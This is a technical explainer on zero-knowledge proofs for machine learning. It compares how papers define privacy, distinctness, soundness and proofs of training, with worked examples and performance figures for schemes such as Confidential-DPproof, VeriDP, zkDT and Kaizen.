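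A company can't use the simulator to cheat, because a real prover has to send T before learning c. For single-message proofs, the simulator needs some other advantage over a real prover. With a trusted setup, it has the trapdoor, and in the random oracle model, it can choose what the hash function returns.

The simulator above works for a client that picks c at random. A dishonest client might instead calculate c from T to try to get a more revealing answer. Only some papers consider such clients. *zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a system for proving that a company trained a neural network as declared, assumes that the verifier follows the protocol but tries to learn about the data and weights. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) considers a verifier that may behave in any way.

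A simulator receives the whole statement, so zero-knowledge does not hide anything in the statement. If a designer listed the three weights among the public values, every proof could contain them and still be zero-knowledge.

NanoZK proves each layer of a language model separately and links the proofs through a chain of public hashes. Wang describes a simulator for each layer that takes the hashes on either side of the layer as input. The hashes themselves hide the activations only if the activations are hard to guess. Suppose a client always sends one of 1,000 standard prompts, and an auditor knows how the model converts a prompt into numbers. The simplified version of the protocol hashes those numbers directly, without the random number that an ordinary commitment includes, so the auditor could hash all 1,000 candidates and look for a match.

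### Proofs that are not zero-knowledge

A proof can be sound without being zero-knowledge. Ghodsi and colleagues presented SafetyNets, the earliest scheme in the survey, in 2017, and Xing and colleagues do not credit it with privacy. It uses the *sumcheck protocol*, an efficient way to prove the total of a very long sum. In its basic form, the protocol reveals partial totals. Suppose a prover wants to show that four secret numbers, 2, −1, 3 and 5, add up to 9. The prover's first message lets the verifier work out that the first two add up to 1 and the last two to 8, and later messages reveal other combinations.

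This does no harm in SafetyNets, because the client supplies the model and the inputs and only wants to know that the server did the calculation. A company with secret weights would need a version that masks the messages. Such versions exist. Sun and colleagues, who also use sumcheck, report that the extra work of masking becomes negligible for large computations. Solberg's Sable is a recent system without this protection.

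A "zk" in a scheme's name does not guarantee privacy. Xing and colleagues attribute no privacy to zkFDL, a scheme for proving that a server combined the participants' models correctly, although it uses a type of proof system that can be zero-knowledge. Even a zero-knowledge proof can't protect data that the scheme exposes in some other way. Readers should therefore check whether the developers claim zero-knowledge for the version they provide, and which values that version makes public.

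### What three honest answers reveal

Suppose a client knows that a company's model has the form y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, and sends it three queries:

- (0, 0) returns 3, so b = 3.
- (1, 0) returns 5, so w₁ = 5 − 3 = 2.
- (0, 1) returns 2, so w₂ = 2 − 3 = −1.

The client now has the whole model, although every proof was perfectly zero-knowledge. A simulator could have made all three proofs from the commitment, the queries and the answers. The proofs also help the client a little by showing that all three answers came from the same weights.

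Reconstructing a linear model with n inputs takes only n + 1 such queries. A neural network is harder to reconstruct, but not because of zero-knowledge. To protect its weights, the company could limit the number of queries or give less precise answers. If it only told the client whether y was above 4, each answer would reveal at most one bit.

Training data can leak in a similar way. In a *membership inference attack*, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, for example because the model is unusually confident about it. If a clinic trained the model only on patients with a certain disease, membership would reveal the diagnosis. In a *reconstruction attack*, the attacker recovers parts of the records themselves. Xing and colleagues argue that adding zero-knowledge proofs creates no new privacy risk, but that designers must ensure the underlying machine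 learning system does not expose the data.

### The survey's membership formula

The 2025 revision therefore defines privacy through membership. An adversary, A, sees the result R, the proof π and a record, and returns 1 if it thinks the record is in the private dataset D. In simplified form, the requirement is

Pr[A(R, π, d) = 1 : d ∈ D] = Pr[A(R, π, d′) = 1 : d′ ∉ D]

The adversary must answer "yes" equally often for a record in the dataset and for one outside it. Xing and colleagues also define a weaker category, *partial privacy*, for schemes that never give the verifier the private data but may let the verifier infer something about it. For example, a bank that keeps its customers' records to itself but sends its new weights unencrypted may have only partial privacy.

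The formula covers the result as well as the proof, so a perfectly zero-knowledge scheme can still fail to satisfy it. A nearest-neighbour model stores its training records and classifies a new case by finding the most similar ones. If a bank released such a model, anyone could look up who was in the data, even if the proof released with it was perfectly zero-knowledge.

The formula is also too strict, because no scheme can satisfy it. Suppose that Ana is a customer of the bank and Ben isn't, so d is Ana's record and d′ is Ben's. An adversary that says "yes" whenever it sees Ana's name will say "yes" with probability 1 for d and 0 for d′. It violates the formula without having learned anything, even if the bank never sends it a result or a proof.

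Exact equality is also too strict a requirement when a commitment is only computationally hiding, because an adversary may have a tiny chance of guessing the random number inside it. Standard definitions therefore require the two probabilities to differ by at most a negligible amount.

A better definition would give the adversary the same records in both cases and change the dataset:

1. The adversary names two datasets that differ in one record. One contains Ana's record and the other contains Ben's in its place.
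2. The bank picks one of them at random and runs the whole task on it, including the commitment and the proof.
3. The adversary sees everything a real client would see and guesses which dataset the bank used.

Recognising Ana's name no longer helps the adversary, because it knows both records in either case. The 2010 model defined the client's privacy through a similar game.

The definition must also account for whether the result is public. If the result stays hidden, the definition can require that the adversary do only negligibly better than chance. If the result is public, the game can still isolate what the proof reveals by allowing only pairs of datasets that give the same result. A definition that also covers what a released model reveals has to permit some leakage.

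That leakage can't be negligible if the model is to be useful. If replacing one record changed the likely result by only a negligible amount, then replacing all one million records, one at a time, would also change it by only a negligible amount. The bank would get practically the same model from any million records, so the model could not have learned anything from the data.

Membership is also a poor fit for proofs of inference, where the private data is usually a set of weights. A proof that revealed whether w₁ was larger than w₂ would leak something about the three-weight model, but that leak has little to do with whether a given number is among the weights. The simulator definition handles such cases better because it rules out any leak from the proof.

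### What can stay private, and from whom?

Privacy was not the main aim of the earliest schemes. In SafetyNets, the client already has the model and the inputs. In VeriML, the client supplies the training data and receives the model after paying, so the proof mainly has to stop the client from getting the weights for free. According to Xing and colleagues, the first serious treatment of privacy in this field was zkDT in 2020, which proves predictions from a decision tree that the client never sees.

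The table shows what current methods can usually hide.

| Information | Can a zero-knowledge proof hide it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, from clients and auditors, if the prover owns them | zkDT, NanoZK |
| Architecture | Usually not, because the circuit describes it | zkDL |
| Hyperparameters, such as the learning rate | Usually not, because both sides agree on them beforehand | zkDL, Confidential-DPproof |
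| Training data | Yes, from the verifier, if the prover owns it | zkDL, Confidential-DPproof |
| User's input | Yes, from an auditor, but not from the company that runs the model | NanoZK |
| Output | Yes, from third parties, but not from the user who needs it | A diagnosis that an auditor sees only as a commitment |

The size of a proof can also reveal information. Wang points out that NanoZK's proofs for a layer are about the same size however wide the model is. An auditor can still count the layers, since each has its own proofs.

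Zero-knowledge hides nothing from the prover. NanoZK's users send their prompts in readable form to the company running the model, as they would with any other online model. Hiding prompts from the company as well would require adding homomorphic encryption or *multi-party computation*, which lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs.

Several provers may also need to hide data from one another. In the example of the banks that jointly train a model, each bank has reason to hide its update from the government and its competitors. One solution is to add secret masks that cancel out in the total. Suppose that banks A, B and C have the updates 2, 5 and 3. A and B agree on the secret number 40, and B and C agree on 10. A sends 2 + 40 = 42, B sends 5 − 40 + 10 = −25, and C sends 3 − 10 = −7. The total is 10, the same as without masks. RoFL, by Lycklama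 and colleagues, is one of the surveyed schemes that use proofs to test updates without revealing them.

Xing and colleagues warn that the party requesting the computation may work with some of the provers. If A and C told the government their updates, it could subtract them from the total and find that B's was 10 − 2 − 3 = 5. Neither the masks nor the proofs can prevent this, because B's update can be calculated from the total and the other two.

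### Limiting what the result reveals

Differential privacy limits how much a result can depend on any one record. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means that swapping Ana's record for Ben's barely changes the chance of any result. δ is a small allowance for cases where this fails. For ε = 0.55, e^ε is about 1.73. Ignoring δ, an adversary who starts out thinking the two datasets equally likely can become at most about 63% sure which one was used. For ε = 8, the limit is about 99.97%.

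The usual way to train a model with this guarantee is DP-SGD. At each step, the company picks a random batch of records and calculates a separate gradient for each one, which measures how that record would change the weights. It shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed limit, sums all the gradients, and adds random noise to the total. If three records give the gradients 0.5, −0.2 and 40, and the limit is 1, the last one shrinks to 1, so an unusual customer can't dominate the total. The company can then choose enough noise to obscure the largest contribution any record could make.

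The noise usually makes the model less accurate, so a company has a reason to leave some of it out. An outsider can test a finished model by attacking it, but a failed attack doesn't show that a better one would also fail. Shamsabadi and colleagues mention a case in which attacks showed only that ε was at least 1.6, while the theoretical limit was 8.

*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dishonest company can defeat such tests. Its service could answer normally until a query contained a valid digital signature, and then return the entire training set. An auditor without the signing key could not find such a query, and therefore needs evidence about the training itself.

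### Proving that training was private

Confidential-DPproof provides that evidence without showing the auditor the data or the model. The company commits to its data and agrees with the auditor on the training settings, which determine ε and δ. It then proves that it ran every step of DP-SGD with those settings.

The company must not choose the noise, or it could try many random seeds and keep the one that gave the most accurate model. The auditor must not know the noise either, or it could subtract the noise from anything the company released. So they create the seed together. The company commits to a random number k, the auditor replies with a random number r, and the seed is k ⊕ r, whose bits are 1 where k and r differ and 0 where they agree. If k is 0110 and r is 1011, the seed is 1101. The company can't control the seed because it fixed k before seeing r, and the auditor can't calculate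 the seed because it never sees k.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the system certified these models, all with δ = 10⁻⁵:

| Accuracy | Certified ε | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.18 | 4 hours |
| 88% | 0.28 | 25 hours |
| 91% | 0.55 | 100 hours |

More training steps improve accuracy, but each step also uses the private data again, so ε rises along with the running time.

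The 91% model is a logistic regression, which has a single layer of weights. Shamsabadi and colleagues trained it on features extracted from the images by a neural network that had already been trained on public data. The proof covers 225 steps of the logistic regression's training. Proving the training of a full image network this way would take far too much computation.

The certified ε also does not quite match the training that the proof covers. The calculation of ε assumes that each batch is a fresh random sample, but in these experiments the company shuffles the data and divides it into batches. Shamsabadi and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch, which is common in practice, and say that their protocol could support fresh random sampling with little extra overhead.

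The certificate also doesn't cover what the company did to the data before committing to it. If the company had copied Ana's record 100 times, replacing one row would hardly change the result, but replacing all of Ana's rows might change it a lot. The standard rule for groups of records would put Ana's limit at 100 × 0.55 = 55, which is too high to protect her.

### Who can check the certificate?

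A Confidential-DPproof certificate should convince only the auditor who took part and people who trust that auditor. The system commits to each secret bit x with a pair of random-looking strings. The company holds a string M, and the auditor holds K, which equals M if x is 0 and M ⊕ Δ if x is 1. Only the auditor knows the string Δ. The company would need Δ to change x, and the auditor could help it forge a proof by sharing Δ.

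*VeriDP* (Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and adds that such commitments are not hiding. Shamsabadi and colleagues say they are, and the construction supports this. For example, an auditor with K = 0110 and Δ = 1011 knows that M is 0110 if x is 0, and 1101 if x is 1. Since M was random, both values are equally likely, so the auditor learns nothing about x.

VeriDP replaces these commitments with ones that anybody can check, and produces a proof after every training step. Each proof also confirms the one before it, so the verifier only needs to check the last. The proofs are 3 to 4 kilobytes, and each takes 2 to 5 milliseconds to check.

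It is less clear what VeriDP hides. Abdolmaleki and colleagues write that the proofs reveal neither the data nor the model parameters, but their formal definition includes both the dataset and the final weights in the public statement. The simulator therefore receives them, so the definition does not protect them. Including the dataset is probably a mistake, because the protocol publishes only a commitment to it. But the protocol lists the weights from the previous step as a public input, so the weights do seem to be visible throughout training. This need not harm the people in the dataset, since the usual calculation of ε for DP-SGD already assumes an adversary sees the weights after every step, but a company that wanted to keep its model secret would need a different design.

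Removing the auditor from the exchange also makes it harder to stop the company from manipulating the seed. In VeriDP, the company picks k, hashes a commitment to it together with details of the training step, and combines the hash with k to get the seed. Before publishing the commitment, a dishonest company could privately try many values of k and keep the one whose noise suits it best. Abdolmaleki and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest including public randomness from an outside source. This works only if the company publishes its commitment before the outside random number appears.

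### A cheaper check

Bell and colleagues reduce the amount of computation by checking the final weights instead of every training step. Their method applies only to models with convex loss functions. They also add a penalty for moving far from the previous weights, which gives the problem a single best solution and limits how much any one record can change it.

Suppose a model has one weight, whose best value is the average of 1,000 records, each between 0 and 1. Replacing one record can move the average by at most 0.001, so a little noise is enough to hide the change. The verifier can check the privacy guarantee without knowing how the company found the average. It only needs to know that the company started with a weight close to the average and added the right noise.

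The full method does this in several rounds. The first uses half of the records, the next a quarter, and so on. In each round, the company finds weights that nearly minimise the error, commits to them, and proves that the gradient at those weights is almost zero. It then adds noise that neither side could choose. The proof requires one gradient calculation per record, however many the company did during training.

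Verification took about three hours on a laptop for MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Confidential-DPproof took about 100 hours on the same dataset, but the new method probably doesn't account for most of the difference. Bell and colleagues say that the number of gradients fell more than fourfold, from 255,280 to 60,000, but the first figure should be 225,280 (55 batches of 4,096), which makes the reduction slightly less than fourfold. The two teams also used different computers and different tasks. Bell and colleagues trained their model only to distinguish zeros from other digits, while Shamsabadi and colleagues used features that another algorithm had extracted from the images.

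The savings do not yet extend to neural networks, although a company could use the method to train the last layer of an existing network. The time also grows in proportion to the number of records, so at the measured speed, six million images of the same size would take about 300 hours.

In theory, anyone can check the proofs if both sides use a trusted public source of randomness. But the program Bell and colleagues tested uses the same kind of commitments as Confidential-DPproof, so for now only the verifier who takes part can trust its proofs.

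## What does distinctness mean?

Distinctness means that the verifier can grade valid results instead of only accepting or rejecting them. It does not mean that a scheme is original or differs from other schemes. Grading matters because honest training on bad data can still produce a bad model.

Suppose two banks fit the model y = wx with the standard least-squares formula, which divides the sum of the products xy by the sum of the squares x². The first bank has the records (1, 2) and (2, 4), so it gets w = 10/5 = 2. The second bank has the same records, except that someone entered the 4 as −4, so it gets w = −6/5 = −1.2. For a new customer with x = 3, the first model predicts 6 and the second predicts −3.6. Both banks can prove that they applied the formula properly. Xing and colleagues call the problem of judging such results "evaluability" and list it as one of the three main challenges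 for zkML.

### The survey's formula

Under the 2025 definition, a scheme has distinctness if there is some task with three different inputs, D₁, D₂ and D₃, for which

Verify(VK, π₁, D_pub, R₁) < Verify(VK, π₂, D_pub, R₂) < Verify(VK, π₃, D_pub, R₃)

Each R is the result for one input, and each π is the proof for that result. The formula requires three different values, so a verifier that returns only 0 (reject) or 1 (accept) cannot satisfy it. Two different accepting grades are enough if Verify rejects one of the three results. If all three results come from honest runs of a fully correct scheme, Verify must accept them all, so the scheme needs three different accepting grades.

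The formula doesn't require the grades to reflect a model's quality. Suppose Verify checks the proof and then returns 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 according to whether the commitment to the model leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by 3. This scheme has distinctness, but its grades give no information about quality. A Verify algorithm that gave the highest grade to the least accurate model would also satisfy the formula.

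The survey's security property does not prevent false grades either. Suppose each bank writes its model's accuracy into the proof, and Verify returns that number without checking it. A bank whose model is 60% accurate could write 0.9. Under the security formula, an adversary wins only if a result that differs from the honest one is accepted, and this bank's result is the honest one. The scheme could therefore be correct, secure and distinct even if every bank chose its own grade.

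A smaller problem arises if Verify returns the accuracy itself. An honest model that got every test case wrong would receive 0, which means rejection. A designer could avoid this by returning, say, (1 + accuracy)/2.

An earlier definition comes from zkDT, the 2020 system for decision trees. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) summarises it: a prover should not be able to get an accuracy accepted for a dataset if the committed tree's real accuracy on that dataset is different. The verifier in zkDT only accepts or rejects.

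### Putting the score in the statement

An ordinary accept-or-reject proof can do everything a graded one can, as long as the score is part of the statement, where a verifier that accepts the proof can read it. To get a graded Verify algorithm, the designer only has to add a last step that returns the score if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not. Knowledge soundness and a binding commitment then protect the score just as they protect a prediction.

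In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the system for proving a language model's score on an auditor's inputs, the public values include the model's architecture, the evaluation texts, a commitment to the weights and the claimed score. The statement can also compare two versions of a model, in which case the prover adds the reference version's weights to the witness. A company could use this to show that fine-tuning improved its model.

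The statement can also give a minimum score instead of an exact one, which reveals less about the model. With a fixed minimum of 90%, a model that scores 91% looks the same as one that scores 99%. If each prover chooses its own minimum, the minimums can be used to grade models, although a prover can always claim less than its model achieved.

### Accuracy

A decision tree classifies a case through a series of questions, such as whether a customer's income exceeds a certain amount. In zkDT, the owner commits to the tree, proves its predictions for all the test cases together, and then proves what fraction are correct. Zhang et al. report that for a tree with 1,029 nodes and 5,000 test cases, the proof took 250 seconds to produce, or 0.05 seconds per case, and was 287 KB in size. Checking it took 15.6 seconds, according to *Paper Review* (2023), a summary of their work.

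*ezDPS* (Wang and Hoang, 2023) proves accuracy for a series of classical methods that remove noise from the data, extract its main features and classify it. It proves that the accuracy is at least a certain value, so the circuit needs no constraints to show that a prediction is wrong. Suppose the three-weight model returns 1, 6 and 4 on three test cases whose right answers are 2, 6 and 4. The company privately reorders both lists to put the correct predictions first, so the predictions become 6, 4, 1 and the answers become 6, 4, 2. The circuit checks that the company reordered both lists in the same way and that the first two entries match. This proves that at least two predictions are right without revealing which ones.

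The scoring adds only four constraints per test case, so nearly all the work goes into proving the predictions. Wang and Hoang tested their proof of accuracy on 64 images, and the proofs were 171 to 226 MB. Xing and colleagues say ezDPS has distinctness, although its verifier only accepts or rejects.

Neither system handles neural networks. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a more general method. The company makes a proof of inference for every test case, and each proof includes a hash of the weights, so anyone can check that the same model produced all the answers. The table gives the paper's proving times for one prediction and the estimated totals for 100 test cases if the company makes the proofs one after another.

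| Model | Weights | Time per prediction | Time for 100 predictions | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 3,600 | 0.3 seconds | 30 seconds | 14 MB |
| Small image network | 19,800 | 3.1 seconds | 5 minutes | 390 MB |
| LSTM, an older type of language model | 29,000 | 35 seconds | 58 minutes | 4.1 GB |
| nanoGPT, a small transformer | 250,000 | 46 minutes | 3.2 days | 219 GB |

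Newer systems such as zkLLMPoT are much faster on large models. South and colleagues also discuss what the company should publish, and this choice still matters. The simplest option is to release the individual proofs along with the model's answers. Anyone can then calculate the accuracy, or any other measure, but a competitor could also use the answers to train a copy of the model. The company can instead make one more proof that combines the others and reveals only the accuracy. This takes more computation, and someone has to audit the circuit that calculates the score.

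Proofs of accuracy could also help people buy and sell models. If the seller sends the model first, the buyer might not pay. If the buyer pays first, the seller might send a worse model. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Zero Knowledge Contingent Payments for Trained Neural Networks*, address this with a scheme known as ZKCMP. It builds on an existing kind of exchange:

1. The seller encrypts the goods, publishes a hash of the decryption key, and proves that the encrypted goods meet the buyer's condition. In ZKCMP, the condition is that the model's accuracy exceeds a threshold.
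2. The buyer locks the payment in a contract on a blockchain, which will release it to whoever reveals a key with that hash.
3. The seller reveals the key to collect the payment, and the buyer uses it to decrypt the model.

*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) describes a protocol in which the buyer sends its own test set to the provider, which has put up a deposit to take part. The provider returns the model's answers with a proof of inference. The buyer then calculates the accuracy itself and pays if it meets the agreed target. The circuit therefore does not have to calculate a score, but the buyer sees every answer.

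### Fairness

A good overall score can hide poor results for some groups. Suppose a face recognition model is right about 92 of 100 test photos. It could be right about 78 of 80 photos (97.5%) for one group and only 14 of 20 (70%) for another. An auditor could find this gap if the company released every answer with its proof, but not if the proof revealed only the total.

A company can instead prove a statement about fairness directly. One common measure, *demographic parity*, compares how often a model gives each group a favourable answer. If a lender's model approves 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the gap is 0.15. If the statement were that the gap is at most 0.05, this lender could not prove it. A small gap is not evidence of good decisions, because a lender that approved loans by tossing a coin would also have almost no gap in a large test set.

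Confidential-PROFITT, another scheme by Shamsabadi and colleagues, covers both the process and the result. It proves that the owner trained a decision tree as declared and that the tree is fair. Tang and colleagues also prove that a model is fair, using a proof system from the same family as Groth16.

FaaS instead uses proofs that an encrypted value is one of several permitted values, without revealing which one. Such a proof can show that a lender's encrypted record contains either "approved" or "rejected", but not that the record matches the model's decision. A lender that had rejected an applicant could therefore record an approval. FaaS assumes that the lender reports honestly, though a lender with an unfair model has a reason not to. An auditor could remove this assumption by requiring a proof of inference for each decision, which would take much more computation.

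### Updates and contributions in joint training

In schemes such as RoFL and NoV, each bank proves that its update to a joint model passes a test, usually a limit on the update's size. The size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. Suppose the limit is 1 and a bank's update to two weights is (0.3, −0.4). The squares add up to 0.25, so the size is 0.5 and the update passes. If the bank multiplies the update by 100 to dominate the joint model, the size becomes 50 and the update fails.

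The update (−0.3, 0.4) also has a size of 0.5, so it passes, although it moves the model in the opposite direction. A size limit restricts how much harm one update can do, but it does not measure whether the update is good. With one fixed limit, the verifier learns only that the update passed.

Buyukates and colleagues go further and evaluate how much each participant contributes, which could help determine how to share a reward. One natural measure is the change in accuracy when a participant joins. Suppose the joint model's accuracy is 80% with bank A alone, and 84% with A and B, with A and C, or with all three. C contributes four percentage points if it joins before B, and nothing if it joins afterwards. The participants have to agree on a formula before a proof can show that someone applied it properly. The scheme by Buyukates and colleagues also requires participants to submit their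 local models in readable form, which may reveal something about their data.

A buyer may want to estimate how much a dataset would contribute before paying for it. *PrivaDE* (2025) presents a way to do this while keeping the buyer's model and the seller's data private. Its score combines how badly the model currently does on the data, how uncertain its predictions are, and how varied the data is. The online part takes less than 15 minutes, even for models with millions of weights. A high score suggests that the model has something to learn from the data. But a model also does badly on records with wrong labels, so these could raise the score too unless the labels are checked separately.

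### Proving a reward model's score

Developers also use models to grade other models. A *reward model* takes a prompt and a response, and returns a score that estimates how good the response is. Developers often use these scores to train language models. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves a reward model's scores. Its example is a marketplace that pays workers according to the scores of the responses they submit. A dishonest provider could use a cheaper model, or reuse the score from another worker's response.

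A valid proof of inference may not prevent this if it is not tied to a specific request. Liao and colleagues changed the information attached to an ordinary proof of inference in six ways, and the proof remained valid each time. Their system ties the score to the request, the committed weights, the rounding settings and the version of the verification software. It rejected every substitution they tried.

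The tests used reward models with one, three and eight billion weights, on inputs of 128 to 1,024 tokens. Each proof took between 49.8 and 206.1 seconds to make and between 1.94 and 5.11 seconds to check. Of two responses, the integer version of each model ranked the same one higher as the original did in 93.5% to 99% of cases. At 93.5%, about one comparison in fifteen would come out differently, which could change who gets paid.

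The proof starts after the provider has converted the text into numbers, so a worker who supplied only text would have to trust the provider for that conversion. Liao and colleagues also do not claim that the reward model is well trained or unbiased. A reward model that preferred long responses to accurate ones would still produce scores with valid proofs.

### Who chose the test data?

A proved score applies only to the test set in the statement. South and colleagues write that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". For example, if a company can choose the test set and its model gets 92 out of 100 cases right, the company can remove the eight cases the model got wrong and prove a score of 100%. The proof would be valid and the statement true.

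Even if someone else chose the test set, the company may have trained the model on it. A model that has memorised the answers can do well on the test and badly on everything else. Luck and colleagues found that a dishonest company can exploit this without breaking any of the cryptography. If it knows the test data in advance, it can get a model certified as over 99% accurate when the model is right on less than 30% of new cases from the same source. They reviewed nine published schemes for certifying models and found six at least partly vulnerable, usually because nothing stopped the company from seeing the test data before it committed to a model. Adding a proof of training does not solve the problem, because the company also chooses the training data.

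The remedy is to change the order of events:

1. The company commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws a fresh random test set and sends it to the company.
3. The company proves the committed model's score on that test set.

The commitment prevents the company from adapting the model after step 2. Luck and colleagues show that zkDT's proofs would fit into this procedure without changes. The auditor cannot safely reuse the test set, because the company has now seen it. South and colleagues suggest that a company or regulator could keep a benchmark off the internet so that developers cannot train on it. This works only if those who take the test cannot pass on the questions.

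A fresh test set also has to resemble the cases the model will be used on. A diagnostic model that does well on a random sample of adults may do badly on children. A random sample will also almost certainly miss a well-hidden backdoor. Wang and Hoang explicitly leave such attacks out of their security guarantee, since finding a backdoor may require looking at the weights the proof is meant to hide.

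### How precise is the score?

A score on a sample is only an estimate of how well the model does in general. If a model gets 92 out of 100 random cases right, the usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100) ≈ 0.053

The model's true accuracy could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 97%, so a rival that got 88 out of 100 right might be the better model. A Verify algorithm that returned 0.92 for the first model and 0.88 for the rival would rank them correctly on this test, but the difference could be due to chance.

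Larger test sets give more precise scores but take longer to prove. At the same accuracy, the margin of error is about 6.6 percentage points for the 64 images in the ezDPS experiment and 0.75 points for zkDT's 5,000 cases. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases. With the small image network in the table above, a company could prove 100 predictions in about five minutes, for a margin of 5.3 points. Reducing the margin to 0.53 points would require proving 10,000 predictions, which would take 8.6 hours.

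Luck and colleagues build this uncertainty into their definition. Suppose the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%. To allow for chance, it accepts any model whose error rate on the test set is at most 7%. With n test cases and an allowance of δ, which is 0.02 here, the probability that it accepts a model whose true error rate is above 5% + 2δ, or 9%, is at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

For n = 10,000, this comes to about 0.0007, or one in 1,500. An allowance of 0.01 would require 40,000 cases for the same confidence.

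A stronger proof system cannot reduce this risk, just as it cannot reduce the risk from checking only a random sample of training steps. The risk also grows with repeated attempts. If a company submitted 1,500 bad models and each had a one in 1,500 chance of passing a fresh test, the chance that at least one would be certified is about 63%. The auditor should therefore limit the number of attempts or use a larger test set for a company that keeps trying.

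## Why do papers define the same properties differently?

Researchers define correctness, security and privacy differently partly because they come from different fields. Their definitions also depend on who holds the data, whether the claim is about how a company trained its model or how well the model performs, and what the company must commit to before the proof begins. For example, some researchers use *proof of training* to mean a proof that a certain algorithm produced a model, while others use it to mean a proof that a model does well on certain texts, however the company obtained it.

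### Different traditions

Proof-system researchers usually define completeness, soundness and zero-knowledge for a relation. Researchers in outsourced computation start from a function with one right answer and define security as the client accepting only that answer. In federated learning, the main threat is a participant that spoils the joint model, so a scheme may be called "secure" because it limits the size of each update, even though a small harmful update can still pass.

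Garg, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, coined the term and drew on both proof systems and outsourcing. They treat training as a function that takes data and random numbers and returns a model. The company commits to the data and the random numbers, trains the model, and publishes a proof and a commitment to the model. The definition has three properties:

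- Correctness: the verifier always accepts an honestly trained model.
- Soundness: a cheating company cannot get a different model accepted, except with negligible probability.
- Zero-knowledge: someone who knows none of the company's secrets could simulate the proof and both commitments.

In the paper by Garg and colleagues, correctness means completeness, as it does in the survey by Xing and colleagues. Garg and colleagues define soundness by comparing the accepted model with the honest one, much like the survey's security formula. But they give the adversary the data and the random numbers, so the adversary knows as much as a real company would.

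However, their soundness formula doesn't tie the model an adversary names to the commitment it submits. The adversary names a model, supplies a commitment and a proof, and wins if the verifier accepts and the named model differs from the honest one. An adversary could therefore train honestly, submit the honest commitment and proof, and name some other model. The verifier would accept because it never sees the named model, so no scheme could be both correct and sound. The formula makes sense if the adversary must also be able to open its commitment to the model it names.

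Garg and colleagues also require the proof to grow more slowly than the training computation. Their proof for a logistic regression trained on 4 GB of data is less than 350 MB. The definition in *ZKBoost* has no such requirement. In one of the paper's tests, the prover and verifier exchanged 52 GB of messages to check 100 trees trained on a breast cancer dataset with 569 records. The messages grow in proportion to the size of the circuit, so ZKBoost might not count as a proof of training under Garg and colleagues' original definition.

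*ZKBoost* also defines security by comparing the protocol with an imaginary trusted referee. The company gives the referee its data and model. The referee stores them and tells the client only that it has received something. When the company later makes a claim, the referee checks it against the stored values and confirms it only if it is true. The real protocol is secure if an attacker can do nothing in it that would be impossible with the referee. This definition covers both soundness and zero-knowledge, because the referee never confirms a false claim and tells the client nothing beyond the receipt and the confirmation.

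Papers sometimes define even "zero-knowledge" in an unusual way. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) lists zero-knowledge and privacy as separate properties. Its definition of privacy is the standard simulator-based definition of zero-knowledge. Its definition of zero-knowledge requires that nobody can tell apart two proofs of the same statement made from different witnesses. Cryptographers call this *witness indistinguishability*, and it is a weaker property. If only one set of weights fits the statement, there is no second witness to compare, so a proof that revealed the weights in full would satisfy the definition. This does little harm in *ZKPROV*, which requires both properties, but someone who read only the definition of zero-knowledge would misjudge what it guarantees.

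### Who holds the data?

If the client supplies the data, the company may have nothing to hide. Xing and colleagues write in the first version of their survey that schemes with only completeness and soundness mostly serve outsourced training, where the client sends the server both the model and the training data.

If the company holds the data, papers differ over what the verifier may see. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) uses "auditing" when the verifier has access to the training data and "certification" when it does not. In the paper by Luck and colleagues, the auditor sees neither the training data nor the model. A company that agreed to an "audit" would therefore need to know whether the auditor would see its training data.

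The two papers also differ on whether a dishonest company can choose its own training data. Tan and colleagues assume that the dataset is authentic, for example because a trusted source supplied it, and they say earlier work on proofs of training does the same. Luck and colleagues allow the company to alter or invent all of its training data. If a lender invents customer records and trains on them as declared, Luck and colleagues' definition must prevent the attack, while Tan and colleagues' definition doesn't cover it.

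Designers can close this gap with an additional proof about the data. Garg and colleagues discuss a company that trains a small model on features computed by someone else's large model. The large model's developer could sign the features, and the company could prove that it knows valid signatures for all of its training data. *ZKBoost* suggests combining a proof of training with a proof that the dataset follows certain rules, such as excluding copyrighted material.

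### Five proofs of training

The strongest claims cover every step of training. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that proves such a claim. After each step, the company commits to the new weights and makes a proof that also confirms the previous proof. Suppose the first step changes a model's only weight from 5 to 4.8, and the second changes it to 4.63. The second proof shows that 4.8 became 4.63 and that the first proof was valid. The client therefore only needs to check the last proof, however long the training took.

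For VGG-11, an image network with 10 million weights, the proof is 1.36 MB and the client can check it in 103 milliseconds. The company needs 22 minutes to prove each step. *zkLLMPoT* cites 882 seconds, or about 15 minutes, from the later conference version. Even at that speed, proving 1,000 steps would take ten days.

zkDL, by Sun and colleagues, also covers every step but does not prove them in order. The company commits to the weights and gradients at each step, which fixes where every step begins and ends. It can then group similar operations from different steps and prove them together. Suppose it claims that 2 × 3 = 6 in one step and that 4 × 5 = 21 in another. The verifier picks a random number r, and the company has to show that

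(6 − 2·3) + r(21 − 4·5) = 0

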